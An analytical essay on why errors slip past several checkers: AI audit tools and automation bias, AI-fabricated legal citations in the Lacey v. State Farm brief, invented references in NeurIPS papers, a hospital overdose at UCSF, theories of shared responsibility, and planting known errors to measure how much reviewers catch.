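Suppose a ledger contains 100,000 entries, 50 of them wrong. A random sample of 100 will usually contain none of the wrong entries. If a tool flags 500 entries, including 35 of the wrong ones, auditors can find far more errors by checking those. But the other 15 are among the 99,500 entries the tool did not flag. Auditors who examine only the flagged entries will miss them, and adding a random sample of 100 from the rest would almost certainly not catch any.

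Scoring an entry also does not replace testing it, since an invented sale may look ordinary in the ledger but have no delivery note. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) similarly states that results for a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional tests of a sample.

The guidance also describes how auditors can miss obligations even when an AI tool works correctly. In its example, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and doesn't look for other obligations, some of which should appear in the accounts. Nobody checks for those obligations, just as nobody checked the figures in the report with the wrong total.

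### Whether firms measure the effect

When the FRC examined the six largest firms in 2024, none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one compared usage with targets. They therefore couldn't systematically tell whether a tool helped auditors catch more misstatements or led them to look less carefully elsewhere.

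All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. These tests measure how the software performs but don't cover what auditors do with its results. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations on its approval form, while others said they covered them in training and guidance. The FRC encouraged firms to measure the tools' effect on quality.

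By July 2026, the FRC reported that transaction scoring and automated matching of evidence were increasingly common. Its inspectors had seen little use of generative AI in audits in the previous year, although some firms had begun using it to carry out audit procedures and write documentation. The regulator planned to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI. Some firms had also begun to look for curiosity when hiring, partly because staff might rely too much on automated results.

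The 2026 guidance warns reviewers about automation bias and suggests that they may need to form an independent view. For example, an auditor might identify the main risks in a set of accounts and compare them with the AI's list. The comparison will be more informative if the auditor writes their own list before seeing the AI's. In another example from the guidance, an AI tool summarises a company's board minutes, and the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes as well.

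The FRC accepts that a lighter review may be appropriate when a tool has done consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. That is a reasonable use of time, but reviewers can become complacent when a tool is reliable. *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, quotes a commentator named Clark who thought the guidance gave too little space to automation bias compared with process and compliance.

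The guidance also suggests having one language model review another's output, or having the same model review its own with different instructions. Kohli found that errors are correlated between models, so such a review would probably catch fewer mistakes than an independent check. A human auditor might catch more by going back to the original invoice or contract.

### KPMG's parallel audit

In 2026, KPMG used more than 100 AI agents to audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, while its accountants carried out the normal audit. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), the agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. A partner signed off the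 experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its actual audit opinion.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that the AI sometimes asked better questions than the regular team and went deeper into several issues. In one area, a person had to intervene because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. These are the firm's own impressions of one audit. The Irish Times doesn't report how many misstatements each audit found or missed, so the comparison doesn't show which one caught a larger share.

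Running the audits in parallel protects the real audit opinion from the AI's mistakes, but it also removes the situation in which auditors might check less, because the regular team was not supposed to rely on the agents. KPMG plans up to 20 larger trials and hopes eventually to sell AI-based audits, in which staff would have to decide how much of the agents' work to check. To test whether staff check less when they see the AI's conclusions, the firm could plant the same misstatements in practice files and show those conclusions to only some teams.

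KPMG says its system records every interaction between the agents and the documents, down to individual characters. These records would help an investigator find where an agent went wrong, but they would not show how closely the partner had read the agent's conclusion before accepting it. The regulator still holds the partner and the firm responsible for the result. Mark Babington of the FRC said that "the auditor remains accountable" whatever technology a firm uses.

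## Fabricated citations that passed several professionals

A lawyer who presents a brief to a United States federal court is responsible for it, much as an audit partner is responsible for a signed opinion. Under the court's rules, the lawyer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the arguments. Part of that inquiry is checking that each cited case exists and contains the quoted words, which takes little judgement. Yet invented citations have got past teams of lawyers, and past scientists reviewing research papers.

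### How invented cases reached a court

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm, which had withheld internal documents, claiming they were legally privileged. Her lawyers came from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle the document dispute, and he agreed to take an extra brief from each side. His order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025) includes sworn statements from three of Lacey's lawyers, so a reader can follow the citations from one person to the next.

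Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial. He used the AI tools CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to research an outline, and on 9 April 2025 he emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. The associate wrote the brief from the outline and his own research. Both partners commented on the draft, and an associate at Ellis George helped revise it. Copeland then said that his firm would finalise and file the brief, which was filed on 14 April with his signature.

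| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Assumption about the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, partner at Ellis George | Wrote the outline, commented on the draft, signed the brief | The lawyers drafting the brief would check them |
| Associate at K&L Gates | Wrote the draft and checked the cases he had found himself | Somebody had already checked those in the outline |
| Partner at K&L Gates | Made general comments on the draft | Ellis George would check them before filing |

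The lawyers were facing sanctions when they wrote these statements, so they had a reason to present their assumptions as honest mistakes. Wilner said he had no reason to doubt them.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were false. Software that checked only whether each case existed would have missed most of the errors. But checking even a few citations against the originals would probably have revealed a problem. If nine of 27 citations are wrong, a random sample of three has a 72% chance of including at least one wrong citation, and a sample of five has an 89% chance.

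Wilner discovered the problem because the brief had impressed him and he wanted to read the cases it cited. He wrote that he had almost included the invented material in an order. Both sides had filed their briefs at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers had no chance to answer Lacey's brief and expose the errors first.

### A correction limited to the reported errors

Wilner emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not verify. About two hours later he received a new version that replaced those two but still contained roughly half a dozen other errors. The partner at K&L Gates later said he had been confident that the problem was probably limited to what Wilner had identified and probably came from formatting and filing trouble.

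But Wilner had looked up only some of the cases. Two bad citations in a partial check were a reason to suspect the rest, yet the lawyers treated his email as a complete list of the bad ones. Similarly, the developers who started from ChatGPT's code review found few of the problems it had left out.

It isn't clear who filed the new version. Wilner attributes it to K&L Gates in the order, while the partner at K&L Gates says Copeland filed it, and Copeland's signature is on it. The K&L Gates associate had checked the two replacements and sent the accompanying email.

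After Wilner demanded an explanation, all three lawyers went through every citation and signed for the corrections, but they had not checked the corrections independently. Their lists are almost identical, and Copeland says he compared his findings with his colleagues'. All three place a passage from one case on page 477, although Wilner had already told them he had found it on page 483.

Wilner concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He threw out Lacey's extra briefs and refused her further access to the disputed documents. He also ordered the two firms, not Lacey, to pay a total of $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and penalised no individual lawyer.

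### Invented references at NeurIPS

In January 2026, a similar problem came to light at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers the conference had accepted. They work for GPTZero, which sells the tool they used. The tool searches the web and academic databases for each reference and flags any it cannot match. A member of staff then checks the flagged references by hand.

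They published 100 confirmed cases in 51 or 53 papers (the article gives both numbers), about 1.1% of the papers examined. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. Some of the references closely resembled real publications, with a changed title or a few invented co-authors. Others should have looked wrong to anyone who read them, such as one that listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and several with identification numbers ending in a row of Xs.

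A single paper contained 13 of the 100 invented references. If three reviewers had each had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of those 13, the chance that nobody noticed any would have been less than 2%. More likely, the reviewers never read the reference list, or saw something odd and let it pass. GPTZero looked only at accepted papers, so the count leaves out any paper that reviewers rejected after noticing invented references. The 100 cases therefore don't show how often reviewers catch them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorts the same 100 references by how they differ from real publications, which may help explain why some were harder to spot than others.

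Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026) that the conference's board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. This seems to have happened in some cases. One research team said that a mistake had occurred in generating a reference, and gave the details of a real article with a different title.

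A blogger mocked the board's reply in the title of a critical post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). The board is right that a false reference doesn't change an experiment's results, but such a reference can prevent readers from tracing a claim to its source. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that this matters particularly in AI research, where results are hard to reproduce.

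### Whether reviewers had to check references

The board also said that in 2025 it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations, meaning material made up by an AI system. The reviewers therefore had some duty, but the instruction did not necessarily require them to look for invented references. A reviewer who never looked up a reference, and so never noticed a false one, could believe he had followed the instruction.

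Other guidance directed reviewers to matters other than checking citations. The NeurIPS guidelines call for thorough comments on a paper's technical aspects, not only on its organisation or grammar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) condenses 13 sets of reviewing guidelines, including those for NeurIPS 2025, into ten major criteria. None of the ten is whether the references are real, although a summary of major criteria could easily omit a minor instruction. The closest is whether a paper covers the relevant literature sufficiently.

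NeurIPS had also tried to make reviewers more careful by warning in 2025 that it might reject grossly negligent reviewers' own papers. The chairs who oversee reviewers could recognise an empty or placeholder review, but they would have no reason to question a detailed technical review whose writer had never looked at the reference list.

Authors had the clearest duty, because NeurIPS's policy on language models makes them fully responsible for a paper's content, whatever tools they used, and prohibits "citations of non-existent material". Reviewers were supposed to catch authors' mistakes, but apparently nobody was specifically assigned to look up references.

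Lack of time may partly explain why reviewers missed the fabricated citations. Submissions to the main track rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. If each paper has 50 references and each reference takes a minute to look up, a reviewer would need 50 minutes per paper. Checking every 2025 submission once would take about 18,000 hours. Having three reviewers check each one would take about 54,000 hours, two-thirds of it repeated work. A reviewer might sensibly spend those 50 minutes on the paper's experiments instead, particularly if software could look up the references.

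### A diffused duty and an unassigned one

A duty is diffused when several people have it and each relies on another to carry it out, and unassigned when nobody has it. The error looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what each person thought their job was.

The Lacey brief is a case of diffusion of responsibility, because each of the three lawyers thought that somebody at another stage had checked the citations or would check them. Copeland, who signed the brief, and the associate who drafted it both said afterwards that they should have checked. If one of the lawyers had asked the others before filing who was checking the outline's citations, each would have named someone else.

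Diffusion of responsibility may only partly explain why reviewers missed the invented references in NeurIPS papers. All the reviewers of a paper shared the duty to report an invented reference, so each may have left it to the others. But nobody seems to have been assigned to search for invented references. Diffusion predicts that reviewers who shared a paper with fewer others would check more references, but no published comparison shows whether they did.

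If three reviewers each have a 20% chance of catching a false reference, and they miss independently, together they have a 49% chance. A fourth would raise that to 59%, provided the others didn't become less careful. If nobody looks at references, a fourth reviewer adds nothing. ICLR, another large AI conference, hired GPTZero to check future submissions after the company found 50 invented references in papers under review there, according to Goldman.

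### Reviewers who accept but don't read

A shared duty becomes weaker still if some of the reviewers only appear to do the work. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models what happens when AI can write a plausible review of a paper that the reviewer has not read. Each potential reviewer can decline the invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. The payoffs are

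declining: 0

reading: *R* + *ψ* − *c*

AI report: *R* + *γψ*

*R* is the bother of accepting at all, and is negative. *ψ* is the reward for a report that looks like a real evaluation, and *c* is the effort of reading, which is lower for more conscientious people. *γ* is the AI's capability, from 0 to 1, and determines how much of the reward an AI report earns. Submitting an AI report becomes worthwhile when *γ* reaches −*R*/*ψ*.

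Suppose *R* is −3 and *ψ* is 10, so the threshold is 0.3, and 100 potential reviewers have effort costs spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| AI capability | Accept the invitation | Read the paper | Share of reports based on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

At the threshold, the same 70 people still read the paper, but 30 others who would have declined now accept and submit AI reports. Hakobyan describes a sudden collapse in effort there, but people who would have read the paper stop doing so only as AI improves further. An editor who counted completed reviews would see an improvement at first and no change afterwards. At a capability of 0.6, there would be a 22% chance that none of a paper's three randomly chosen reviewers had read it.

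The editor can use a detector to discard some of the AI reports. If *γ* is 0.6 and the detector catches 60% of the AI reports, it removes 36 of the 60 in every 100 reports. Of the 64 left, 40, or about 63%, come from people who read the paper. The remaining reports are more informative on average, but nobody has read more carefully. Hakobyan assumes that reviewers ignore the detector when they decide what to do.

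If reviewers expected detection, an AI report would earn its reward only 40% of the time. With the same payoffs as before, its average payoff would be −3 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 10, or −0.6. That is worse than declining, so 30 people would decline and 70 would read. On these numbers, announcing the detector does more good than discarding the reports it catches. Effort in the Berlin experiment also recovered because people expected feedback on their own performance.

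Hakobyan recommends that journals combine detection with a higher acceptance rate. Detection makes reviews more informative, which also gives authors more reason to spend time polishing their papers, and accepting more papers compensates them for that effort. The argument is theoretical and treats reading as all or nothing. A reviewer who studied every experiment but skipped the references would count as fully diligent, so catching AI-written reviews would not by itself catch invented references.

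### Checking the reviews themselves

Wang and colleagues propose checking the claims in a review, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A second evaluator would independently check whether each important judgement is clear and supported by the evidence before it influences the decision. A reviewer could not alone turn their own criticism into a recommendation to accept or reject. Authors could challenge judgements, and unsupported reviews that had affected a decision would stay on the record.

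Under this arrangement, a well-supported AI review could count even though Hakobyan's detector might discard it. A careless human review would pass the detector but might fail the second evaluation.

People and AI systems could also check each other's reviews, and some evidence suggests they would notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people, and no human had mentioned 26% of the issues that AI reviewers raised. A person and an AI system would therefore probably raise a wider range of issues than two AI systems. The person would still have to reject bad criticisms, since the AI reviewers often exaggerated minor issues and misunderstood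 the methods of particular subfields.

A person or AI system that evaluates only another reviewer's criticisms would not catch an invented reference that the review doesn't mention. The second evaluator would have to go back to the paper and look up its references.

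## An overdose that passed every check, and who answers for it

In July 2013, a children's hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times his usual dose of an antibiotic. A doctor had ordered the dose, a pharmacist had approved it, a robot had packed it, and a nurse had scanned its bar code. The pharmacist's job was to check every order, whereas nobody at NeurIPS seems to have had the job of looking up references. The case therefore shows how hard it can be to say who answers for an error, even when the duty to catch it is clear.

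### From the order to the patient

The hospital belongs to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. According to the book's chapter *The Error*, the boy had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and had come in for a colonoscopy. He normally took one 160 mg tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day.

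The error arose from a correction. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the pharmacist told the doctor to change the dose in her original entry to 160 mg. She typed 160, focusing on the number and assuming the unit was already right. The software accepted doses in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept the unit from the earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram. The number of tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the order became 160 × 38.5 = 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

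An alert appeared, and she dismissed it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from PSNet, a US government patient safety site. The advice was reasonable for most alerts, though not for this one. The primer says that the vast majority of such alerts have no clinical importance, and cites a study in which primary care clinicians received more than 100 a day. The hospital's software also could not distinguish a serious error from a slight inaccuracy, Seegert reports in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*.

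Hospital rules required a pharmacist to approve every order for a child before it reached a nurse (The Digital Doctor's chapter *The Pharmacist* describes the job). This pharmacist also dismissed an alert. In the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says that four pharmacists shared a room the size of a camper van while alerts came up on every other medicine. The pharmacist had asked the doctor to change the order to 160. When he saw 160, he assumed the rest of the order was right, because he was checking that the doctor had made the change. His request may have made the error harder for him to see, much as a nurse who hears the dose announced is less likely to notice that the syringe is wrong.

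The order then went to a $7 million robot, which matched the number of tablets to the order but had no way to check the order itself. Wachter thinks that a technician pouring tablets from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Noticing an absurd number of tablets was a by-product of filling orders by hand, so automating the task removed that check.

The nurse had joined the hospital straight from nursing school about ten months earlier and was working on an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed large to her. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. Wachter adds that she did not want to look foolish and did not feel she had permission to stop the process. She questioned the dose, but she assumed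 that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it deliberately, and she expected the bar code to reveal any mistake.

She scanned the first tablet, and the system showed that 38 more were due. Wachter explains that at this stage the bar code is meant "to defend the order", which means making sure the nurse gives what the doctor and pharmacist approved.

The boy swallowed all the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

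### How many of the steps were checks

Wachter counts five or six opportunities to catch the error. He uses the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. The model can make a process look safer than it is, because some safeguards may be unable to catch a particular error. The robot and the scanner, for example, would have let through any dose that the doctor and pharmacist had approved.

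If the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each missed one overdose in five, independently of one another, all three would miss 0.8% of overdoses. Counting the robot and the scanner as two more independent checks with the same miss rate would reduce that estimate to 0.03%, which is 25 times too low. Even 0.8% is probably an underestimate, because the pharmacist relied on the doctor and the nurse relied on both.

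The nurse also took the scan as evidence that the dose was right. But it would have matched whether the order was correct or mistaken, so it should not have changed how likely she thought a mistake was. Such a scan can still do harm if it settles a doubt that would otherwise have led her to ask a colleague.

### Causing an error, having to catch it and deserving blame

Being responsible for the overdose can mean three things. A person causes or helps cause an error if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. A person has a duty to catch the error if their role requires them to look for errors of that kind. A person is to blame for missing it if they had that duty, could reasonably have fulfilled it, and have no adequate excuse.

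| | Part in the overdose | Duty to catch it | Considerations about blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Entered the order | Yes, for her own orders | Dismissed a correct alert, but colleagues had told her to ignore alerts |
| Pharmacist | Approved the order | Yes, for every child's order | Missed what his job was to find, but worked amid constant alerts |
| Robot and scanner | Packed the tablets and confirmed the order | No, they only matched tablets to the order | Cannot deserve blame |
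| Nurse | Gave the tablets | Yes, before giving a medicine | Had doubts and went ahead, but every signal she received was reassuring |
| Managers and software designers | Chose or accepted the unit default and the alerts | Yes, to provide checks that work | Depends on what they knew and could change |

Cause is the easiest question to settle, because one checker is enough to stop an error. If the doctor, the pharmacist or the nurse had refused to go on, the boy would not have taken the tablets. Likewise, each lawyer who could have looked up the citations in the *Lacey* brief could have stopped the error there. Members of a committee that votes nine to nothing for a bad policy can each truthfully say that their own vote made no difference, but checkers rarely have this excuse. When several of them miss an error, the dispute is therefore usually about their duties and excuses.

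Whether people can be excused depends partly on what they could have known. Less than five months before the overdose, *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) used a toddler's case to discuss errors in weight-based dosing for children, and warned that computerised ordering can introduce automation complacency. The general danger was therefore foreseeable, which counts more against people who configure ordering systems than against a new nurse. The paper doesn't show that anyone at UCSF knew about this particular default.

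Wachter's view of blame has changed. He says patient safety specialists began by attributing errors to bad systems and never to bad people, partly because doctors would otherwise have heard only the threat of a lawsuit. He still thinks this is mostly right. But when hospitals blamed the system for staff cleaning their hands only half the time, he saw dispensers every three feet and concluded that people were ignoring a reasonable rule. Dismissing alerts is harder to condemn than skipping hand cleaning, because a clinician who spent 30 seconds on each of 100 alerts a day would lose 50 minutes, nearly all of it on warnings that did not matter.

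Fear of blame may produce more alerts. The PSNet primer cites a 2016 commentary that found developers reluctant to remove alerts because they feared being held liable if a patient was harmed without one. Each extra alert gives the developer a defence but adds to the number that clinicians ignore. The record shows that a person dismissed the alert, so an investigator may classify the result as human error. In another interview with PSNet, Wachter mentions a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thinks this is probably too low, because people may not attribute an error to technology when someone ignored a warning after 57 others that day.

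### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Because many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decisions, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejects two common responses, the hierarchical one, which puts the responsibility on whoever is at the top, and the collective one, which puts it on the whole organisation or everyone in it. At UCSF, the first would mean blaming a chief executive who never saw the order, and the second would mean blaming a surgeon in another building as much as the pharmacist.

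Thompson prefers personal responsibility, which depends on causal and volitional criteria. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. An investigator can then treat each person separately, but people in large organisations have many excuses, since few of them know everything the others are doing.

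Computers add to the difficulty. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society: many hands, the belief that software faults are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies' ability to own software without being liable for the harm it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit these barriers for newer data-driven systems.

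The overdose fits some of these better than others. Many hands were involved, and it would be easy to say that the computer ordered 39 tablets. But the excuse that all software contains bugs would not apply, because the software did not malfunction. Somebody had configured the unit field to keep the last unit, and could have configured it differently.

Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define the problem of many hands more strictly, as a case in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They list conditions for individual responsibility, including the capacity to act as a moral agent, a causal contribution, knowledge, freedom and some wrongdoing. A member is not responsible if any one of these is missing, but the group as a whole may still meet them all.

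The overdose probably does not meet this definition, because the doctor and the pharmacist each seem to have done something wrong, even if they deserve little blame for it. Responsibility looks fragmented, since no one answers for the whole sequence. The doctor answers for the unit, the pharmacist for approving the order, and managers for a system in which an alert about a dangerous dose looked like a trivial one.

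The case would fit if the doctor had been unable to see the unit, the pharmacist had been required to approve an order every 20 seconds, and the hospital had taught nurses that a successful scan meant a safe dose. The doctor, pharmacist and nurse would each have had a good excuse. But the hospital would have had all this information, spread across its departments, and could have put it together.

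### Shared blame, responsible groups and designed roles

Adding reviewers would dilute each person's responsibility only if there were a fixed amount to divide. Legal damages are divided this way, because the injured person should be paid only once. *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* describes a cardiologist who prescribed three times the typical dose of a heart drug and a pharmacist who did not notice. The patient had a stroke and later died of complications. A jury awarded $1 million, holding the cardiologist responsible for $750,000 and the pharmacist for $250,000.

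The pharmacist still had a full duty to check the dose, not a quarter of one. If a second pharmacist had also missed the error, the first would have been no less careless, though each might have paid less. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner treats responsibility this way in a report that finds separate breaches by a children's doctor, two pharmacists and the pharmacy, and also criticises the health board, without letting any finding cancel another.

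This answers the checker who says that others missed the error too, but it doesn't help when every individual has a good excuse. In that case, the group itself may be responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. They argue that it is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the evidence about its options, and has control over which one it takes.

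Their argument depends on the fact that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether to switch on a new ordering screen. They agree to do so if a majority thinks the units are clear and a majority thinks the alerts work.

| Manager | Are the units clear? | Do the alerts work? | Would this manager switch it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
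| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the agreed rule, the hospital switches the screen on, although two of the three managers think it unsafe. If a patient comes to harm, A and B can say they were right about the screen, and C can say that a majority agreed with each of C's judgements. Pettit calls such cases a problem of no hands, because the group may be responsible when no member is.

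Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that this conclusion is too quick and that the apparent shortfall in individual responsibility comes mainly from the method of analysis. In the example, it matters what else each manager could have done. A and B could have objected when they saw that the rule was about to approve a screen that most of them distrusted, and all three managers chose the rule. If we count these choices, it is much harder to find an outcome for which nobody is responsible.

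The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* discusses another objection, that punishing a group harms people who did nothing wrong. A large fine might leave a hospital with fewer nurses. But holding a group responsible can also mean requiring it to explain and repair what went wrong, and often only the group can do that. UCSF later changed its software and internal procedures, according to Seegert. The nurse could not have changed how the ordering screen handled units, though she could have apologised to the family.

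Another reply is to design roles in advance so that someone is always accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes negative responsibility, which concerns blame and punishment, from positive responsibility, which concerns the duties that come with a role. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, returns to the problem of many hands and treats it as a question of how to design responsibility in complex organisations. On this approach, one person would answer for the unit default and another for the number of useless alerts, whether or not a patient had yet been harmed.

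The pharmacist's case shows the limit of this reply. His role was explicit and covered every child's order, and he had the power to stop any of them, but he still missed the overdose. Designing a role ensures that there is someone to ask afterwards, but to catch the error, that person also needs enough time and a screen on which a 39-fold overdose looks different from a rounding error.

### Do machines leave a responsibility gap?

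The robot and the scanner followed fixed rules, so an engineer could have predicted what they would do with an order for 38½ tablets. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines are different. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can foresee and control what it does. When a machine changes its behaviour through experience, its makers can no longer predict it and its operators cannot control it closely enough. On his view, this leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm the machine does.

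Others deny that such a gap exists. Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that any gap depends on the arrangements people make, not on the technology, since people decide whether to use machines that no one can answer for. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there are several ways to hold someone responsible, such as demanding an explanation or a change in conduct, and that these remain possible when blame in the usual sense does not fit.

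Their disagreement is partly about what people must be able to foresee. Suppose a hospital uses a learning system to check orders and knows from tests that the system misses 5% of dangerous ones. If 100 dangerous orders arrive in a year, the hospital should expect about five misses. Nobody can predict which orders the system will miss or why. But whoever approved the system accepted that number of misses, and can explain whether it was better than the alternative and what other check was in place.

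A defender of Matthias could reply that accepting a reasonable risk is not wrongdoing. If the system misses fewer dangerous orders than a pharmacist would, the manager who approved it may deserve praise, and still nobody is to blame for the fifth patient. That seems right, but it is also true of many accidents that don't involve machines. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for some software, under which the producer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. This would compensate the patient and give the producer a reason to reduce errors, even if nobody was to blame.

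None of this removes the responsibility of people who could have caught the error. Even if a learning system had approved the 38½ tablets, the nurse would still have had them in front of her.

### Blame that falls on the nearest human

The opposite worry is that a person will get too much blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

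Elish's description fits the nurse's position in the system as a whole better than it fits her final decision to give the tablets. She was new, she was working on an unfamiliar ward, and she had no say over the unit default, the alerts or the robot. But she had time to think, unlike an operator who has only seconds to take over from a failing machine. She unwrapped the tablets one by one and gave them to the boy by hand, and she could have stopped simply by leaving them on the tray.

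The hospital dismissed none of the staff, and Wachter, with their agreement, published an account that traced the error back to the ordering screen. But when The World retold the story, it began with the nurse looking at 39 tablets. It blamed technology in general terms and described no other staff member's actions, leaving out the doctor's entry and the pharmacist's approval. Wachter says the nurse started to cry when he asked what she had been thinking.

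Other nurses fared much worse. Swansea University describes a case in which, based on computer records, a hospital disciplined more than seventy nurses for alleged negligence and five of them faced criminal prosecution. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who gave expert evidence, found unexplained gaps in the data. It was also implausible that seventy nurses had all made the same errors. The trial revealed that an engineer at the company responsible for the system had deleted crucial data, and the court released the nurses. Thimbleby has written for BCS, a professional body for computing, that nurses must respond quickly under heavy workloads, while programmers may have years to anticipate problems.

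Blaming people according to what they knew can also go wrong. The nurse noticed that the dose was strange and the pharmacist apparently did not, so she would look worse, although she came closer to catching the error. A rule that punishes people for doubts they failed to act on, but excuses those who never looked, would give the next nurse a reason not to look closely. The pharmacist had a duty to examine the order, and that has to count against him even if he never suspected anything.

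Seegert reports that Wachter wants hospitals to let anyone "stop the line" without repercussions. This would have made it easier for the nurse to interrupt a busy colleague. If each interruption took five minutes and only one in a hundred revealed a serious overdose, staff would spend a little over eight hours to prevent one, compared with the extra week or so this boy spent in intensive care.

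## Measuring what each checker catches

The number of orders that a hospital's pharmacists query each month doesn't show what share of the dangerous orders they catch. A pharmacist who queries two orders may have received only two dangerous ones, or may have received 20 and missed 18. To work out the share, the hospital also needs to know how many dangerous orders the pharmacist missed. The simplest way to find out is to put known errors into test orders.

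### What a count of reported errors leaves out

Suppose a second reviewer reported 20 errors last year and 10 this year. The drafts may have improved, the first reviewer may be catching more, or the second reviewer may be reading less carefully, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

A long list of findings can also mislead. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. GPT-5.5 caught 66 of the errors in 704 comments without extended reasoning, and 71 in 512 comments with it. Across all the systems, those that caught more errors tended to comment more, but Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct.

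Knowing that most of a checker's reports are correct doesn't help much either. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83%) that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers, but the same checker caught only 60% of the 90 mistakes they planted. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that a review system can raise the share of its reports that are correct by dropping doubtful ones, which leaves no record of any real errors among them.

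### How to plant errors

A planted error is an error that somebody deliberately puts into the work to test whether a checker finds it. The organiser has to decide how many to plant and how to make them realistic, hide them and remove them afterwards.

Planting many errors in one document makes it unlike normal work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 errors in almost every paper, but spread them over three copies with four errors each. They also gave the reviewers a clean copy, which showed how often a reviewer reported an error that wasn't there. A firm could instead plant one error in every fifth report, giving it 20 tests in 100 reports.

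Litvak's first planted errors were so easy that the AI models caught nearly all of them. Harder errors were made by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. The organisation's own past failures are a good source of realistic errors. For example, an editor can recreate a wrong total that once reached a client, using different figures in a different table.

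The person who plants the errors should choose the places at random, keep the list private and take no part in the check. Checkers can know that some documents contain planted errors, as long as they can't tell which. Tracked changes, an odd font or a recent editing date would reveal a planted error.

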